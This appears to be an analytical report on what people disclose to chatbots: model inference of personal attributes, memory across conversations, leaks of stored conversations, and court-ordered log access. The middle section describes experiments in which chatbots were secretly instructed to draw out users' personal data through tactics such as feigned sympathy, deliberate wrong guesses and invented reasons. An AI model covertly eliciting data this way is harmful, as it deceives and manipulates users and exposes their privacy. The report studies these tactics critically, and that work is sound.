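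The question was also so broad that someone who asked a chatbot how to request a raise, and didn't mention it to a colleague, could truthfully answer yes. At one point DuckDuckGo describes the parents' answers as things they had "never shared with another person", which is a much stronger claim. Even a secret told only to a chatbot doesn't show that someone is generally more open with it, because they may have told their doctor many other things that they never told the chatbot. A third of users could therefore have confided something only in a chatbot, even though most experiments find that people tell machines no more than they tell a person.

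NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes a 29-year-old woman who told ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts before her death but did not tell her therapist, parents or best friend. A single case can't show how often this happens.

### Emotional and crisis conversations

OpenAI can measure such conversations across all of ChatGPT. Its latest published estimates appear to be the ones from October 2025 in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025).

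| Possible sign | Users in a given week | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal thoughts or plans | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |

In the first row, the share of users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts. Some people appear in more than one row.

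These shares are small, but OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) reports that more than one billion people use ChatGPT each week. If the rates had stayed the same, about 1.5 million people a week would show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and about 700,000 would show possible signs of psychosis or mania.

OpenAI acknowledges that small errors make a large difference at such low rates. If its system flags 0.15% of users and wrongly flags one user in 2,000 (0.05%), a third of the people it flags are false alarms. The system also misses people who only hint at their distress or don't mention it. The figures therefore give a rough idea of scale, and a change from one year to the next could come from a better detector.

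Crises are a small part of emotional conversation. Among Karnam's donors, 5.7% of conversations were about mental health and 10.1% were about other health topics, from skin care to medication doses. Someone who asks how to sleep better after a divorce has disclosed something personal but would not be counted in OpenAI's table.

### How a model infers what nobody stated

The counts so far cover what people wrote, but a reader can often work out more. A woman might write that night shifts on the ward are wearing her out and that her ex has the boys this weekend. A reader could make a good guess at her job, her marital status and whether she has children, though she stated none of them. This is called attribute inference. *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (Kwesi, Cao and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which language models inferred personal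 attributes with up to 85% accuracy, 240 times as fast as human profilers and at a hundredth of the cost.

To measure how much a model gets right, researchers need to know the truth about the person, which ordinary transcripts don't provide. Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*, solved this by starting from the truth and creating the conversations. They worked in five steps:

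1. They took 240 profiles from a large American health survey, 80 each from people with low, moderate and serious psychological distress. Each profile had 21 attributes, such as age, occupation, marital status, diagnoses and whether the person was in counselling.
2. They had one language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, play the person described in each profile. They told it to write casually and briefly, and to treat personal information as private by default.
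3. They had another model, GPT-5.4, play a supportive chatbot. It did not see the profile. The simulated users sent about 12 messages on average.
4. They gave GPT-5.4 the finished transcript and asked it to infer the 21 attributes, with up to three guesses for each, ranked by likelihood.
5. They compared the guesses with the original profile.

Wang and colleagues report that 33–41% of each profile was recoverable and that the model's first guess was right 76.5% of the time. An attribute counts as recoverable only if the model found evidence for it in the conversation and guessed it correctly. The accuracy figure covers only the attributes for which the model made a guess. Because the recoverable share already excludes wrong guesses, multiplying the two figures would count those errors twice.

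### A count for one person

For the average simulated user, the model made a guess about 9.03 of the 21 attributes. The number it got right on the first guess was

9.03 × 0.765 ≈ 6.9, and 6.9 / 21 ≈ 33%.

With three guesses allowed, accuracy rose to 94.3%, so

9.03 × 0.943 ≈ 8.5, and 8.5 / 21 ≈ 41%.

A stranger using this model to read one conversation would therefore learn roughly seven facts about the person, get about two more wrong, and learn nothing about the other twelve. The published rates for each attribute imply that four or five of the seven would concern mental health, such as a diagnosis or a course of counselling. The other two or three would be things like age, marital status or whether the person had children.

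The figure of seven is more informative than 8.5, because three guesses make some questions too easy. Wang and colleagues divided distress into only three levels, for example, so three guesses are bound to include the right one. This also weakens their finding that 239 of the 240 conversations exposed at least one of six sensitive facts, since the level of distress was one of the six. Every simulated user had also come to talk about their mental health, so it would be surprising if a conversation revealed nothing about it.

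Lucky guesses also count towards the seven. Most people are heterosexual, for example, so a model that guessed this for everyone would usually be right without learning anything from the conversation.

The seven facts also weren't all inferred in the strict sense. If a simulated user mentioned that her therapist was away, the model could easily conclude that she was in counselling. Wang and colleagues stress the gap between what people disclose and what a model can infer, but they counted an attribute as disclosed whenever the model found evidence for it, whether stated or hinted at. The study therefore measures how much a reader could learn in total, but not how much of that would surprise the person who wrote it.

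In the most revealing conversation, the model got 11 attributes right on the first guess and 15 within three guesses. The attributes described a married 43-year-old woman with a master's degree who worked in a hospital, lived with her child, and had been diagnosed with anxiety and depression. She had received counselling in the past year but had since stopped. A colleague might well recognise her from this profile, even without a name.

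### Can simulated users stand in for real ones?

Simulating users let Wang and colleagues know the correct value of every attribute without putting any real patient's words at risk. A study of real people would have to collect their medical details along with their private conversations, and few people would agree to that.

To check whether the simulated conversations were realistic, Wang and colleagues ran the same model on transcripts of real counselling sessions. It found evidence for an average of 9.11 attributes per real session, almost the same as the 9.03 in the simulated conversations. But the simulated users revealed more about their symptoms and less about who they were. The model found evidence of how depressed the person was in 86% of simulated conversations but only 27% of real sessions. It found evidence of the person's sex in 25% of simulated conversations and 86% of real sessions,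 and of their age in 47% and 88%.

We can estimate how this changes the count by combining the rates from the real sessions with the model's accuracy on the simulated ones, keeping the simulated rate where the two sets of conversations did not clearly differ. The total is still about seven facts, but about three now concern mental health and four are demographic. That may be worse for the user, because demographic facts help a stranger identify the person whose diagnosis they are reading. But people in the real sessions were talking to a counsellor, who may routinely ask about their family and work, so conversations with a chatbot could contain less demographic information.

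The simulation is least convincing on what people choose to hold back. Flemings and Annavaram (2026), in *PrivacySim*, tested whether language models could predict the privacy choices of 1,000 real people, including some from Zufferey's and Tran's surveys. They gave nine models details about each person, such as their experience with AI and their attitudes to privacy, and asked how that person would answer questions about sharing data. The best model matched the person's real answer 40.4% of the time. The nine included Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model that simulated Wang's users. This result is a reason not to rely on the simulation's details, but it doesn't invalidate the simulation, because predicting one person's answer is harder than producing a realistic range of behaviour across 240 people.

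The design of the simulation may also explain one of Wang's findings. Exposure was almost the same at every level of distress (40%, 41% and 41% of the profile when three guesses were allowed), and Wang and colleagues conclude that all users face a similar risk. But they told every simulated user that it was going through a difficult period, even if its profile showed little distress. Real people with little distress might never start such a conversation, or might say less if they did.

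One conversation about a personal problem can probably give a reader using a good model several correct facts about the writer, including some the writer didn't mean to reveal. The figure of seven depends on these 21 attributes and these simulated people, and it would be lower for a conversation about a recipe.

### Memory across conversations

Wang's model used one conversation per person, but Karnam's donors had an average of 461 each. Many chatbots now carry information from one conversation to the next so that users don't have to repeat themselves. Kwesi and colleagues note that adapting to a user in this way requires building a profile of them.

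The simplest effect of memory is that more facts come up. If a fact comes up in a share p of conversations, the chance that it comes up at least once in n conversations is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ,

provided the conversations are independent. In Wang's simulated conversations, the model found evidence of the user's occupation 45% of the time. After five such conversations, the chance would be 1 − 0.55⁵ = 95%. The same sum for all 21 attributes gives about 14 with some evidence after five conversations, compared with nine after one. Real conversations are not independent, since someone who avoids mentioning their job once will probably avoid it again, so 14 is likely to be too high for five conversations about the same problem. But people also bring new subjects. Karnam and colleagues found that their donors used ChatGPT for an increasingly wide range of topics, and a tax question can reveal an income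 that would never come up in a conversation about insomnia.

Memory also links facts that are harmless on their own. Suppose the woman in Wang's most revealing conversation had asked the same chatbot, a month earlier, to improve a letter that named her hospital. If the hospital employed 1,500 women, about 40 of them might be 43 years old, and only a few of those would be married with a master's degree and a child at home. The two conversations together would nearly identify her, although neither would alone. Some of the people Kwesi and colleagues interviewed in 2025 carefully left their names out of emotional conversations. People who do this can lose that protection if they use the same account to write their CV.

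In Wang's study, the right answer was often the model's second or third guess, and another conversation could help correct the first. Conversations over a year could also reveal changes that no single message shows. A man who mentions a glass of wine with dinner in January and a bottle in June has disclosed that he is drinking more, even if he hasn't noticed it himself.

The same ability can protect people. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2026) describes updates that help ChatGPT spot a growing risk from subtle cues that emerge over time. A person in danger may never say so clearly in any one message, so a chatbot that judged each message alone could miss the danger. To catch such cases, the system has to infer mental states that people haven't disclosed, as Wang's model did.

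Users can often turn off a chatbot's memory, but this may not delete their past conversations. In the 87 apps that Kwesi and colleagues audited for their 2026 study, the memory setting controlled whether the chatbot could recall those conversations, and deleting them was a separate option. Someone who turns memory off but deletes nothing may still have years of conversations stored under one account, and anyone who obtained them could use a model to analyze them all at once.

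## Can a hostile operator make a chatbot draw out more?

People ordinarily decide for themselves what to tell a chatbot, but a hostile operator can have it ask for personal information. Researchers have run two experiments with chatbots secretly instructed to do this, and people answered readily in both. But in the larger experiment, the chatbots that asked most openly also got the most false answers. Neither experiment shows how easily people would reveal a secret that could seriously harm them.

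### The operator's position

A hostile operator can use the system prompt to make a chatbot collect facts about the user while it does its advertised job, such as giving career advice. The user sees only a chat window and a description of what the chatbot is for.

The operator could be a single person with little technical skill. In *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025) point out that several websites let anyone publish a chatbot by writing instructions for an existing model. OpenAI's store alone has more than three million chatbots. But an operator like this usually knows nothing about the users at the start and can't make them tell the truth.

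### Four strategies and three models

Zhan and colleagues ran their experiment from King's College London and recruited people through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Participants knew only that they would try out a chatbot and give feedback, and they could talk about anything. Afterwards the researchers explained the real purpose and let people withdraw their data. They removed 98 people for failing attention checks, barely using the chatbot or giving careless survey answers, which left a final sample of 502.

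The researchers wrote four sets of instructions:

- The harmless chatbot simply held a conversation.
- The direct chatbot openly asked for personal information at every turn.
- The benefit-based chatbot dealt with the user's request first and then asked.
- The reciprocal chatbot also helped and then asked, but it offered sympathy, told short stories about other people's experiences and promised confidentiality.

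Each set ran on three models (Mistral 7B and a small and a large version of Meta's Llama 3), which made 12 chatbots, and 40 to 45 people used each one. A program then searched the conversations for 103 kinds of personal information, from names to credit card numbers. Its results agreed well with a human coder's on a sample of 60 conversations.

| Chatbot | Personal details disclosed | Perceived privacy risk | Trust | People confirmed to have given false details |
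|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Close to none | Low | High | 3 |
| Direct | Most, level with benefit-based | High | Lower than harmless or reciprocal | 16 |
| Benefit-based | Most, level with direct | High | Lower than harmless | 17 |
| Reciprocal | Fewer than direct, more than harmless | Lower than direct or benefit-based | No clear difference from harmless | 4 |

Zhan and colleagues published the counts of details only as a chart, but their test statistics show how much the instructions mattered. They used the Kruskal-Wallis test, which ranks all the participants by how much they disclosed. Dividing its result, H, by the number of participants minus one gives the share of the variation in ranks that a factor accounts for. For the four strategies this is

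218.96 / 501 ≈ 0.44,

and for the three models it is 14.08 / 501 ≈ 0.03. The instructions therefore explained about 44% of the variation and the choice of model about 3%. Forty-four per cent is a very large effect for this subject.

Most of the difference in disclosure is probably because the malicious chatbots asked for personal data and the harmless one did not. The harmless chatbot rarely requested personal data in 85% of its conversations, so people had little reason to mention their age or nationality. This also makes the experiment's best-known figure hard to interpret. King's College London's press release, *AI Chatbots can be exploited to extract more personal information* (2025), reported that malicious chatbots could get people to reveal up to 12.5 times more. If people revealed almost nothing to the harmless chatbot, a modest number of details would be a large multiple of that.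 For example, if they told it 0.4 details on average, 12.5 times as many would be five.

Comparing the three malicious chatbots is more informative about strategy, because all three asked for information at similar rates. Helping people first made no detectable difference to how much they disclosed. This may be because the direct chatbot also helped first in 54% of its conversations, without being told to. Sympathy and stories were associated with fewer disclosures.

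### Was the reciprocal chatbot the most effective?

The paper's abstract calls social strategies such as reciprocity "the most effective", and the press release repeats this. Euronews (2025) went further and reported that people were more likely to share personal information with chatbots that first used empathy or emotional support. This is true compared with the harmless chatbot, but the counts show the opposite compared with the direct one.

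The claim makes sense only if "effective" refers to more than the amount of data collected. Zhan and colleagues state their finding more accurately near the end of the paper: reciprocal chatbots "elicit less but more truthful data". They also describe the reciprocal chatbot on the large Llama model as one of the two most productive of the 12. The reciprocal strategy may therefore have done worse mainly on the small models, whose expressions of sympathy could be less convincing. This is worth testing because current models are far more capable than any of the three in the study.

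### Amount, truth and suspicion

The evidence on false answers is unusually good. Zhan and colleagues asked participants whether they had given the chatbot fake information, then checked some of the conversations against the age, gender, country and other details that Prolific already held. They could check 41 of the people who admitted faking, and 40 had given false details. Of those 40, 33 had talked to the direct or benefit-based chatbot. Some participants hardly hid it, including one who gave a name and added that it was "fictitious for safety reasons".

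People who claimed to have been truthful were a little less reliable. The researchers could check 20 of them, and three had given details that did not match. With so few people, the true share could be from about 3% to 38%. Some mismatches may also be innocent, since a person's job can change after they fill in a profile.

The low numbers for the harmless and reciprocal chatbots need some caution too, because people mentioned fewer personal details to these chatbots, and a lie about age is detectable only if the person mentions an age. But in the survey, participants also reported significantly more faking with the direct and benefit-based chatbots than with the other two.

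An operator who wants accurate information would have to weigh the extra answers against the extra lies. Suppose the direct chatbot collects ten details per person and the reciprocal one collects seven, 90% of them true. The reciprocal chatbot then yields 6.3 true details, and the direct one does better only if more than 63% of its details are true. Nobody has published the share of true details for each chatbot, so we don't know which would yield more. A false detail also harms an operator more than a missing one, because nobody can tell it from a true one until somebody acts on it.

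The operator also risks making people suspicious. People expressed discomfort in 34% of conversations with the direct chatbot and 19% of those with the benefit-based one. "I felt like I was being interrogated," one wrote. Another had sought help with changing jobs and expected questions about skills, but the chatbot asked for a name and an age. No participant reported discomfort with the reciprocal chatbot, although a few found its stories inauthentic.

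Participants in a single paid session have to finish the conversation to earn their money, so suspicion has few consequences. Outside a study, an uneasy user can close the window or report the chatbot, while someone who feels understood may come back the next day. Harmless chatbots that confide in people have kept them disclosing for weeks. The experiment could therefore understate how useful the reciprocal strategy is to a patient operator.

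Unease did not always stop people from answering. The large Llama model often asked several questions at once, and participants were more likely to think it asked for too much, but they still told it more than they told the smaller models. Mistral collected the least, largely because it tended to stop asking questions after the first few exchanges.

### Malicious chatbots and a form

Earlier studies compared forms with scripted chatbots. Zhan and colleagues compared a form with language models, but only malicious ones. They showed 50 new participants an optional form that promised a more personalised chat in return for details such as age, city, income and religion. Only 12 people (24%) filled in any of it, whereas 39 of 40 people disclosed something to the benefit-based chatbot on the large Llama model, and 40 of 43 to the reciprocal one.

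The answers were also richer. Most people told these two chatbots about things such as relatives, living arrangements or health problems. One participant who wanted honeymoon advice described how the couple had met at 16 and said the participant's mother still opposed the match. Only three people answered the form's open question, and one of those answers was "I like country music".

The gap between 24% and more than 90% is far too large to be due to chance, but it overstates the effect of the conversation itself. The form described itself as entirely optional and had a button for continuing without it, so refusing took one click. Refusing the chatbot meant ignoring a question or saying no, perhaps several times. Even mentioning a hobby to a chatbot counted as disclosure. The researchers also chose the two most productive chatbots for the comparison, so "more than 90%" does not describe all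 the malicious ones.

Zhan and colleagues also contrast the 84% and 88% of questions that people answered for these chatbots with the 6% of people who completed the whole form. These are different measures. Someone who filled in 13 of the form's 14 listed fields would score 93% on the first but count as a failure on the second.

The form did not get more honest answers, at least from this small group. Four of the 12 people who used it gave false details, including all three who completed every field. To test the effect of conversation more fairly, researchers could give a chatbot the same questions, the same statement that answers are optional and a button to skip each one.

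### Going after one kind of information

Half of the chatbots in *Power of Words* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) had to obtain one particular kind of information, such as financial or medical details, rather than take whatever people offered. They had to do this while helping with something else. The November 2024 experiment involved 84 people in China, most of them university students. Each person had nine conversations about study, work or everyday life.

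The chatbots used four tactics: moving gradually from a general subject to a personal one, making a wrong guess that the user would want to correct, mentioning what other people do, and inventing a reason for needing the information. Some chatbots kept to one tactic and others chose at random. An adaptive version chose a tactic based on how willing and how precise the user seemed. The baseline chatbot used none of the tactics, but it had the same secret goal and also tried to avoid seeming intrusive.

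With the tactics, 61.7% of conversations produced at least one item of the kind the chatbot was after. Without them, 20.2% did. The headline figure of 205.4% is the relative increase:

(61.7 − 20.2) / 20.2 ≈ 2.054.

A 205% increase means the success rate roughly tripled. The study did not test an ordinary chatbot, so the figure does not show how much more people disclosed than they would have to one.

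The same paragraph of the paper then reports each tactic's gain over a different baseline, 32.7%. The published rates for the six versions with tactics range from 46.2% to 73.3% and average 57.1%.

| Comparison | With tactics | Baseline | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headline figures | 61.7% | 20.2% | 205% |
| Average of the six versions | 57.1% | 32.7% | 75% |
| Adaptive version only | 73.3% | 32.7% | 124% |

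Zhang and colleagues do not explain why there are two baselines. The published success rates for the six kinds of information average about 62%, so the headline pair may be an average over kinds of information and the other pair an average over conversations. The typical gain from a tactic could be 75% or 205%, depending on which baseline is right.

Two other reported figures cannot both be right. People who used the chatbot that mentioned what others do gave it an average of 0.31 targeted items per conversation, but 53.5% of those conversations contained at least one such item, which would make the average at least 0.535.

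The groups were also tiny. Seven versions of the chatbot in two settings make 14 groups of six people. Nine conversations per person give more data, but a talkative person is likely to be talkative in all nine. Disclosure rates varied almost eightfold in this experiment, so one or two forthcoming people could change a group's result. The main statistical test appears to treat conversations by the same person as if they came from different people, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

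If individual success rates had a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, the margin of error on the difference between the 36 people who faced a tactic and the six who did not would be roughly 22 points. The headline gap of 41.5 points would be well above that margin, but the 24.4-point gap from the second baseline would be only just above it. The tactics probably worked, but the ranking of one tactic above another is much less certain.

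The evidence that targeting works is strongest for information that people rarely volunteer. Chatbots targeting financial details obtained some in 60% of conversations, compared with 18% for chatbots with no particular target. The figures were 55% and 20% for medical details, and 44% and zero for information that helps to prove someone's identity. Targeting was hardly necessary for habits and lifestyle, which people mentioned in 89% of conversations without it.

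One participant gave a phone number to a chatbot that offered to send study reminders, a service it had made up. Another refused to share a work password because company policy forbade it. This suggests that a firm rule can protect people even when a chatbot gives a plausible reason for asking.

Zhang and colleagues did not check any of the answers, to protect participants' anonymity. Participants said afterwards that they had used genuine information, but the London experiment found a good deal of faking when people felt pressed. A made-up phone number would count as a success here, so the 61.7% is the share of conversations in which people gave the right kind of answer. The share with a true answer could be lower.

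### Did people trust the attacking chatbots more?

In Zhang and colleagues' study, people trusted the adaptive version of the chatbot more than the baseline when it was not seeking specific information, but trust did not differ clearly between the versions when it was (p = 0.15). These results support a narrower claim than the paper's report that people "paradoxically" rated the attacking chatbot as more empathetic and trustworthy.

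The researchers measured empathy by counting the comments in which participants described the chatbot as friendly or understanding, not by asking for ratings. Such comments were common for some tactics, but the adaptive version does not appear among those tactics. Some participants who used it in the targeted setting found its tone impersonal.

The baseline had the same hidden goal, so a higher rating also doesn't show that people preferred a malicious chatbot to an honest one. The London experiment did include a harmless chatbot, and participants trusted the reciprocal version about as much. With about 125 people per strategy, that experiment could have missed a difference smaller than about 0.35 standard deviations. Still, both results suggest that people can't rely on feeling distrust when a chatbot is malicious. Several of Zhang's participants assumed that the chatbot needed answers to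 its personal questions to help them, which is often true of an honest chatbot.

### Newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated either experiment with a model released in 2026. In the closest study, *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026), 1,035 paid participants asked a chatbot for everyday advice. Some of the chatbots had hidden aims, including obtaining users' data. The researchers measured how much participants' beliefs changed, for example about whether companies act in users' best interests, but not what participants disclosed. They mainly used GPT-4o, and in a smaller repeat with Gemini 2.5 Flash, beliefs changed by almost the same amount.

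Shen and colleagues also cite an experiment by Sabour and others (2025) in which a hidden aim alone influenced people's decisions nearly as much as explicit psychological tactics did. If the same is true of disclosure, an operator may gain more from giving a chatbot a hidden aim than from choosing its tactics. *Power of Words* is weak evidence against that, because the tactics it tested did seem to help.

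*The Anatomy of Conversational Scams* (2026) studies longer scam conversations, but it has one model play the scammer and another the victim. Such a simulation can show what a model will write, but not whether a person would answer.

A better model could be more dangerous in a hostile operator's hands. It might keep asking questions, unlike Mistral, and ask them one at a time, unlike the large Llama model. But it might also refuse the operator's instructions more often. Zhang and colleagues conclude that their attack works equally well with different models, but GPT-4o wrote the replies in every condition. They varied only the model that worked behind the scenes to choose tactics and make the chatbot less noticeable. Their result is therefore little evidence about whether a more capable model would draw out more if it wrote the replies.

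### From paid participants to real secrets

Participants in these experiments may have been unusually willing to answer. Zhan and colleagues accepted only people who had completed at least 500 tasks on Prolific, with an approval rate of 98% or more. Such people routinely answer strangers' questions, and their future work depends on cooperating. They also knew that researchers were running the study, so they could reasonably expect someone to protect their data.

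Zhan and colleagues reply that many participants lied to the chatbot about facts that Prolific already held, which suggests that they treated it as a real risk. This is a good argument that their caution was real, but it is weaker evidence about the disclosures, which were mostly of age, hobbies and country. Many people would tell a stranger their age, and participants disclosed health conditions and income less often.

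Facts like these can still be useful to a criminal. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 people who had worked inside romance scams, many of them victims of trafficking. One described having to learn each target's name, age, job, city, family background, hobbies, daily schedule and investment experience during the first few conversations. The scam team then decided whether the target was worth pursuing. Much of that list matches what people told Zhan's chatbots.

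Gressel and colleagues also tested whether trust leads people to act. For a week, 22 volunteers exchanged messages with a human and a language model, believing both were human. On the last day, each partner asked them to install a harmless app. 46% complied with the model's request and 18% with the human's, or about ten people against four. By a standard test for paired answers, this difference would be statistically significant only if all four who complied with the human also complied with the model. The two partners recommended different apps, so one app may have been more appealing. Because the volunteers thought the model was a person, the result may not apply to an assistant that people know is a machine.

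The experiments could also underestimate the danger, because few participants had a pressing reason to confide. Someone who is seriously in debt has to describe the debt to get useful advice. Chiu and Foote found that users of companion apps were selective about what they shared and kept in mind the company behind the app, but those people had time to learn what made them uneasy, and a person in a crisis may not.

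A hostile operator can exploit this by choosing what the chatbot is for. In either experiment, the man who drinks a bottle of wine a night might have given his age and town without mentioning the wine. He would probably bring it up himself with a chatbot that offered help with drinking, so the operator would not need to ask manipulative questions.

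## What happens when stored conversations are exposed?

Even when a chatbot's operator is honest, other people can later read the conversations it stores. Since 2024, strangers have gained access to stored conversations through search engines, unsecured databases and court orders, and the largest incidents involved millions of people. We know much less about what happened to those people afterwards. The clearest evidence of what criminals do with intimate disclosures comes from Vastaamo, a Finnish psychotherapy company whose patients had confided in human therapists.

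### Shared links and public feeds

Most chatbots have a share button that copies a conversation to its own web address. Anyone with the address can read the copy, and search engines can list it if they find it. In 2025 ChatGPT also let people tick a box to make a shared conversation discoverable by search engines. OpenAI withdrew the option after Fast Company found thousands of these conversations on Google (Morris, 2025, *OpenAI will no longer let ChatGPT conversations be discoverable on Google*). Some users may have ticked the box thinking they were only sending a link to a friend.

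A researcher then collected nearly 100,000 of the conversations. 404 Media's *Nearly 100,000 ChatGPT Conversations Were Searchable on Google* reports that they included discussions of confidential contracts and people's attempts to understand their relationships. Most were probably harmless. Mollaeefar and colleagues found private data in 7% of shared ChatGPT conversations, and at that rate about 7,000 of the 100,000 would contain it.

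Pressing the share button in Grok, xAI's chatbot, seems to have been enough to make a conversation searchable. BBC's *Hundreds of thousands of Grok chats exposed in Google results* found nearly 300,000 conversations on Google, and Forbes counted more than 370,000. Some contained detailed medical questions. Meta's AI app had a public "Discover" feed, where people posted medical information and worries about work, apparently by mistake. More than 10,000 people signed a petition asking Meta to change the design, according to Mozilla Foundation's *Meta* (2025).

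The problem returned in July 2026, when Reddit users found a search phrase that brought up shared conversations with Claude. Some reportedly contained names, addresses and the keys to cryptocurrency wallets, according to Nolan's *A trove of users’ seemingly private conversations with Anthropic’s Claude AI chatbot* (2026). Anthropic replied that it does not give search engines a list of shared chats. According to Axios' *Users' Claude creations are showing up in Google search* (2026), the company also said that a link becomes searchable only after someone posts it where a search engine can reach it.

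The conversations soon disappeared from Google, but many of the links still worked. Other sites may keep copies. 404 Media's *More than 130,000 Claude, Grok, ChatGPT, and Other LLM Chats* describes a collection that anyone could read on the Internet Archive.

All these figures count conversations, and nobody has worked out how many people wrote them. Nobody appears to have documented theft or blackmail that began with a shared link, although a stranger who found a wallet key could have emptied the wallet.

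### Leaks from chat and companion apps

A shared link exposes one conversation that the user chose to copy, while an unsecured database can expose everything a user ever typed.

| Service | What leaked | Reported size | What is known to have followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muah.AI (2024) | Email addresses with prompts for AI images, many of them sexual | 1.9 million email addresses | Reports of attempted extortion |
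| Chattee Chat and GiMe Chat (2025) | Messages to AI companions, with device identifiers | About 43 million messages from over 400,000 users | No known misuse |
| Chat & Ask AI (2026) | Complete chat histories | 300 million messages from over 25 million users | The developer fixed the flaw |
| MyLovely.AI | Sexual prompts | 113,000 prompts, nearly 70,000 of them tied to a user ID | Somebody posted the data on a dark web forum |
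| 302.ai (2026) | Business files and chat logs | 17.6 million files, including over 144,000 chat logs | No confirmed malicious access |

Chat & Ask AI is a "wrapper", an app that passes its users' messages to models from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. According to 404 Media's *Massive AI Chat App Leaked Millions of Users Private Conversations*, the app's developer, Codeway, had set up its database so that almost anyone could register as an authorised user and read it. The model companies' own systems were not at fault. The independent researcher who found the flaw took a sample of a million messages, which included requests for help writing suicide notes. The CyberWire reports that Codeway fixed the flaw within hours of hearing about it. Nobody has shown whether someone with bad intentions had found it earlier.

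The number of users is a poor measure of how much each of them stood to lose. Chat & Ask AI's figures come to about 12 messages per user. They may also include customers of Codeway's other apps, whose data leaked too, according to Malwarebytes' *AI chat app leak exposes 300 million messages* (2026). Fox News' *AI girlfriend apps leak millions private chats* reports that users of the two companion apps had sent an average of 107 messages each. That leak contained no full names or email addresses, so a blackmailer would first have had to match the device identifiers to people.

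The chat logs described in Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files, Including Private Chats* (2026) made up less than 1% of the 302.ai leak. The rest included business documents, according to Abdullahi's *302.ai Data Leak Exposes Private Chats and 17.6M Files* (2026).

The breach at Muah.AI, which offered "AI girlfriends", comes closest to a case of demonstrated harm. Have I Been Pwned's *Muah.AI Data Breach* notes that many of the prompts described the sexual exploitation of children. The law firm Linklaters points out in *The muah.ai data breach* that users may not have realised that the company stored their prompts alongside their email addresses. It compares the breach with the 2015 breach at Ashley Madison, a website for people seeking affairs, after which blackmailers threatened to expose users who didn't pay.

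Reports of extortion followed within weeks. However, Malwarebytes' *AI girlfriend site breached, user fantasies stolen* (2024) leaves unclear whether the extortionists were using what people had typed or only their email addresses, so we can't tell how much the conversations themselves added to the danger. For MyLovely.AI, Malwarebytes' *NSFW app leak exposes 70,000 prompts linked to individual users* warns users to expect sextortion, but this is still a prediction.

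### Vastaamo

Vastaamo ran psychotherapy centres across Finland. In 2018 an intruder copied its patient database, which held therapists' notes, contact details and national identity numbers for about 33,000 people. The patients did not learn of this until autumn 2020, when an extortionist demanded 40 bitcoins (then about €450,000) from the company. Vastaamo did not pay, and the extortionist began publishing patients' notes on the dark web in batches of 100. The extortionist then emailed patients and demanded €200 from each, or €500 if they took longer than a day.

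In April 2024 a Finnish district court convicted a man of more than 9,000 counts of spreading private information, more than 20,000 of attempted extortion, and 20 of extortion. He denied the charges and appealed.

The court's figures suggest that about one victim in a thousand paid. If those 20 people paid what the emails demanded, the extortionist made between €4,000 and €10,000. That is little money for tens of thousands of threats, but emails cost almost nothing to send. The harm went far beyond these payments. Thousands of people learned that strangers could read what they had told a therapist about their marriages, addictions or childhoods, and paying could not undo the exposure.

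Much of this could happen with chatbot logs. An extortionist needs something embarrassing and a way to contact the person, and several of the leaked chatbot databases held both. The two-year delay also shows that a year without incident after a leak doesn't prove that nobody copied the data. Vastaamo's patients all received much the same demand, but a criminal could now use a language model to search millions of conversations for affairs or debts and write a different threat to each person. There is no public record of anyone doing this with chatbot logs.

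But the comparison has limits. Vastaamo knew exactly who its patients were, whereas a chatbot account may be linked only to an email address, and some users give false details. A therapist's notes are also more credible because a professional wrote them. Someone whose chatbot log describes an affair can say, perhaps truthfully, that it was a story or that they were asking for a friend.

The contents also differ, since everyone in Vastaamo's database had sought therapy, while most chatbot conversations are of no use to a blackmailer. But the larger number of chatbot users could make up for this. If just one in a thousand of Chat & Ask AI's 25 million users had written something they would pay to hide, that would be 25,000 people, nearly as many as Vastaamo had patients.

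### Court orders

A lawsuit can affect the stored conversations of people who aren't part of it. The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in late 2023, and it and other publishers wanted ChatGPT's records as evidence that the chatbot had reproduced their articles. In January 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to make OpenAI keep all its logs. But on 13 May, in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025), she ordered the company to keep all output logs it would otherwise delete, even if a user requested their deletion or a privacy law required it.

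OpenAI normally erases a deleted conversation within 30 days. The order covered free, Plus, Pro and Team accounts but not the versions for large organisations and universities, according to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025). ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users that August. The order affected only those who deleted a conversation or used a mode that did not save it, and nobody has published how many did.

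From 26 September 2025, OpenAI no longer had to keep new conversations. Engadget's *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data* reports that the publishers could still access logs already saved under the order, and that OpenAI had to keep data on accounts the newspaper had flagged.

The preservation order raised the chance that conversations would still exist if a thief or another court sought them, but it gave nobody outside OpenAI access to them. A separate ruling gave outsiders access to 20 million consumer conversations from December 2022 to November 2024, which OpenAI had picked at random. In *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy* (2025), OpenAI says that it first removed names, passwords and other identifying details, and that only the newspaper's outside lawyers and their consultants would see the rest.

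OpenAI had wanted to search the sample and hand over only the relevant conversations. Wang rejected that proposal, and Judge Sidney Stein upheld her decision in January 2026. According to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*, he found that she had weighed users' privacy adequately, since identifying details were removed and a protective order restricted use of the logs. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* confirms that the company complied and notes that Anthropic had agreed to produce five million conversations in another case. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million logs from before it began filtering out copied text.

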